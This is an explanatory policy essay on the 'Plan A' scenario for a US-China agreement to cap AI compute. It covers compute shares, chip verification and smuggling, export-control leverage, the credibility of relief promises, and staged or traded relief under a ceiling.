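*Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments ban runaway AI self-improvement and reach superintelligence in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, the two countries would license new chips jointly and send them only to data centres that both can inspect. They would also raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. China signs partly because of relative gains, since it is losing and an "enforced tie" is in its favour.

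But the plan also gives China far more compute. Forethought summarises the assumed shares of the world total:

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

Under *Plan A*, the American compute lead over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, while the world's compute stock grows about fivefold every year from 2030 to 2033. China's stock would have to grow as fast just to keep its 8 percent share, but even on the high path its own factories don't double that stock in any year before 2031. The plan therefore depends on large imports of chips or tools, or on AI-run factories that don't exist yet. In substance it bundles headroom with relief, although Alexander describes the joint licensing as a tightening of today's rules with Chinese auditors added.

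In return, Beijing would give up some control over its compute. American data centres would move to places such as Mongolia, and Chinese ones to Canada. Each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other to keep running, and each country could destroy the other's new compute if it caught a violation. Each would also keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to its holdings before the deal. If the two sides destroyed each other's data centres, China's compute would fall back from about half of America's to a tenth.

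China has so far avoided relying on chips that Washington can cut off, and Washington could cut these off too. But Beijing would have the same power over American chips, which no H200 licence ever offered. The project's own estimate, given in the 80,000 Hours interview, is a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like *Plan A* happens.

### Could Beijing sign, slow the US and cheat?

Washington could see a trap in what Beijing would see as a relative gain, because China could sign, watch the United States stop building and catch up in secret. Forethought worries that *Plan A* would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down, and wants versions that keep more of today's balance.

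Under a plain ceiling on chip stocks, China could gain without cheating, because every chip it made while below the ceiling would be legal and would narrow the ratio between US and Chinese stocks. Secret chips would matter mainly if the ceiling were low enough for China to reach, or if the agreement also limited how countries could use their chips, as both published designs do.

Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would spot big data centres by their size and power use and trace other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

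Smuggled chips make that estimate less reliable for China, because they entered the country on false paperwork. If China holds 4 million H100e, 1.5 percent is 60,000, but Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000, eleven times as much. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100e, but are unsure about 1,000. To hide all the smuggled chips, China would have to spread them over at least 66 sites of 10,000 H100e or 660 sites of 1,000, which would make them much harder to use for a single large training run.

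Beijing has reason to fear American cheating too. If each country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the United States would have 540,000 hidden H100e, nine times as many as China would have hidden and more than an eighth of China's declared stock.

### Controls as leverage, and whether promises count

Some American supporters of export controls don't want to trade them away. Anthropic says the controls have been very successful and wants to keep the United States ahead while there is still time to set the terms of competition. By that reasoning, an equal ceiling would give up the lead that the controls protect.

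Others could accept relief, but only inside an agreement. They take Beijing's requests for memory and design software as a sign that relief is among the few things Washington has that China badly wants. If Washington sells chips for a share of Nvidia's revenue or a better trade deal, they argue, it will have less to offer for a compute cap, which asks much more of China. It should therefore hold relief back until a cap is being negotiated. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* similarly opposes including the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia chip, in a trade deal, and says that loosening the rules on chipmaking equipment would be worse still.

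The type of export control affects how long this leverage lasts. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts "freeze-in-place" controls, which try to contain China's chip industry, with a "sliding scale", which lets American companies sell more in the hope of keeping China dependent. Under a sliding scale, China gets better chips over time without conceding anything. A freeze makes relief more valuable, as long as Chinese factories don't catch up with what Washington withholds.

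The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand is growing quickly. That would strengthen Washington's bargaining position in general. But a cap sets a fixed target, so how much help Beijing needs to reach it depends only on Chinese supply. If output grows as it does on the middle path, relief will be worth much more in a 2027 negotiation than in a 2030 one.

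All this assumes that Beijing would believe a promise of relief, and recent American policy gives it little reason to. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* compares the 2025 reversals over the H20 and H200 to a pendulum. On the December morning when Trump allowed H200 sales, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised a case against people accused of smuggling the same chips to China. Eleven months later, Washington cut off large-scale rental abroad.

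A president who wanted to keep a promise might not be able to. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts can intervene, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a discouraging precedent. It followed the sequence American negotiators would probably want. Iran limited its programme, inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and most sanctions then ended. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed them, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

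A promise of later relief would expose China to the same risk. It would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors at the start, and it couldn't take that information back if Washington then changed its mind. American negotiators have the opposite worry about granting relief first, especially if it includes machines that would keep making chips after China had left the agreement. Washington shouldn't give relief away before an agreement, as the leverage argument holds, but that doesn't show that Beijing should accept relief that arrives long after its own concessions.

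### Relief in stages

The partial bundle that requires the least from Washington is a standstill, in which the US adds no new controls while China complies and lets foreign engineers keep servicing the machines in Chinese factories. It would give China no chips or tools that it can't get now. But if strict tool controls would otherwise push China from the middle path to the low one, a standstill would protect about 12 million H100e of reachable headroom over five years under a ceiling of 20 million. That is far more than any H200 licence so far would add. A standstill would also protect the option value of a high ceiling. Congress could rule out a standstill by passing the MATCH Act first, unless the law let the president waive its rules for an agreement.

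Relief could also rise with verified compliance. Suppose the two countries agree on a ceiling of 20 million H100e and a schedule under which China's stock reaches 6 million at the end of 2027, 8.5 million at the end of 2028 and 12 million at the end of 2029. Each year, once inspectors had confirmed China's declarations, Washington would license enough chips to make up any shortfall from the schedule. If 5 percent of chips go out of service each year, the licences would be as follows, in millions of H100e.

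| Year | Scheduled stock | Licences on the low path | Middle path | High path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | none |
| 2029 | 12 | 2.9 | 0.3 | none |
| Total | | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

On the middle path, this would let China fill 50 percent of its headroom in three years instead of 36 percent. Washington would supply a lot only if Chinese factories did badly, and it could stop supplying after any failed inspection.

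The drawback is that China could import one fewer chip for every chip it made. Beijing wants its own industry to grow, so it might see little benefit in the scheme, and it would have a motive to hide output. A fixed instalment of, say, 750,000 H100e for each year of clean inspections would avoid this drawback, and Washington would give up about as much on the middle path.

Someone would have to decide whether an inspection was clean. If Washington could block an instalment by itself, Beijing would be relying on American goodwill again. The World Trade Organization handles a similar problem by adopting its panels' rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Under a cap, each instalment could likewise go ahead unless both governments voted to stop it. Washington would be unlikely to accept that for chipmaking tools, but might for finished chips, since a wrong decision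 would release only one year's delivery.

The United States would have more reason to keep its promise to supply chips to China if its own compute growth depended on doing so. Suppose the ceiling were 45 million H100e and the United States held 36 million. The treaty could let it add the remaining 9 million in three steps, each only after China had received that year's instalment of chips. An American president who cut off the chips would then face complaints from American cloud companies as well as from Beijing.

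China might be able to sell headroom it can't fill. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the countries in *Plan A* limit economic growth with compute cap-and-trade, in which governments presumably trade allowances much as companies trade permits to pollute. In the example with a ceiling of 12 million, China ends the three years with 2.5 million H100e and 9.5 million of unused allowance. If it sold 5 million of that to the United States for 1 million H200s, the United States would end with 17 million H100e and China with 3.5 million. The United States would then have 4.9 times as much compute as China, almost the same ratio as without the trade, and China would have 40 percent more compute.

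Under such a trade, Beijing would give up the equal ceiling, which anyone who values equal standing would dislike. The trade would also raise the two countries' combined stock from 14.5 million to 20.5 million H100e. Forethought warns that compute built up during a pause would make a race faster if the agreement collapsed, and that concern applies to any relief that fills headroom with chips.
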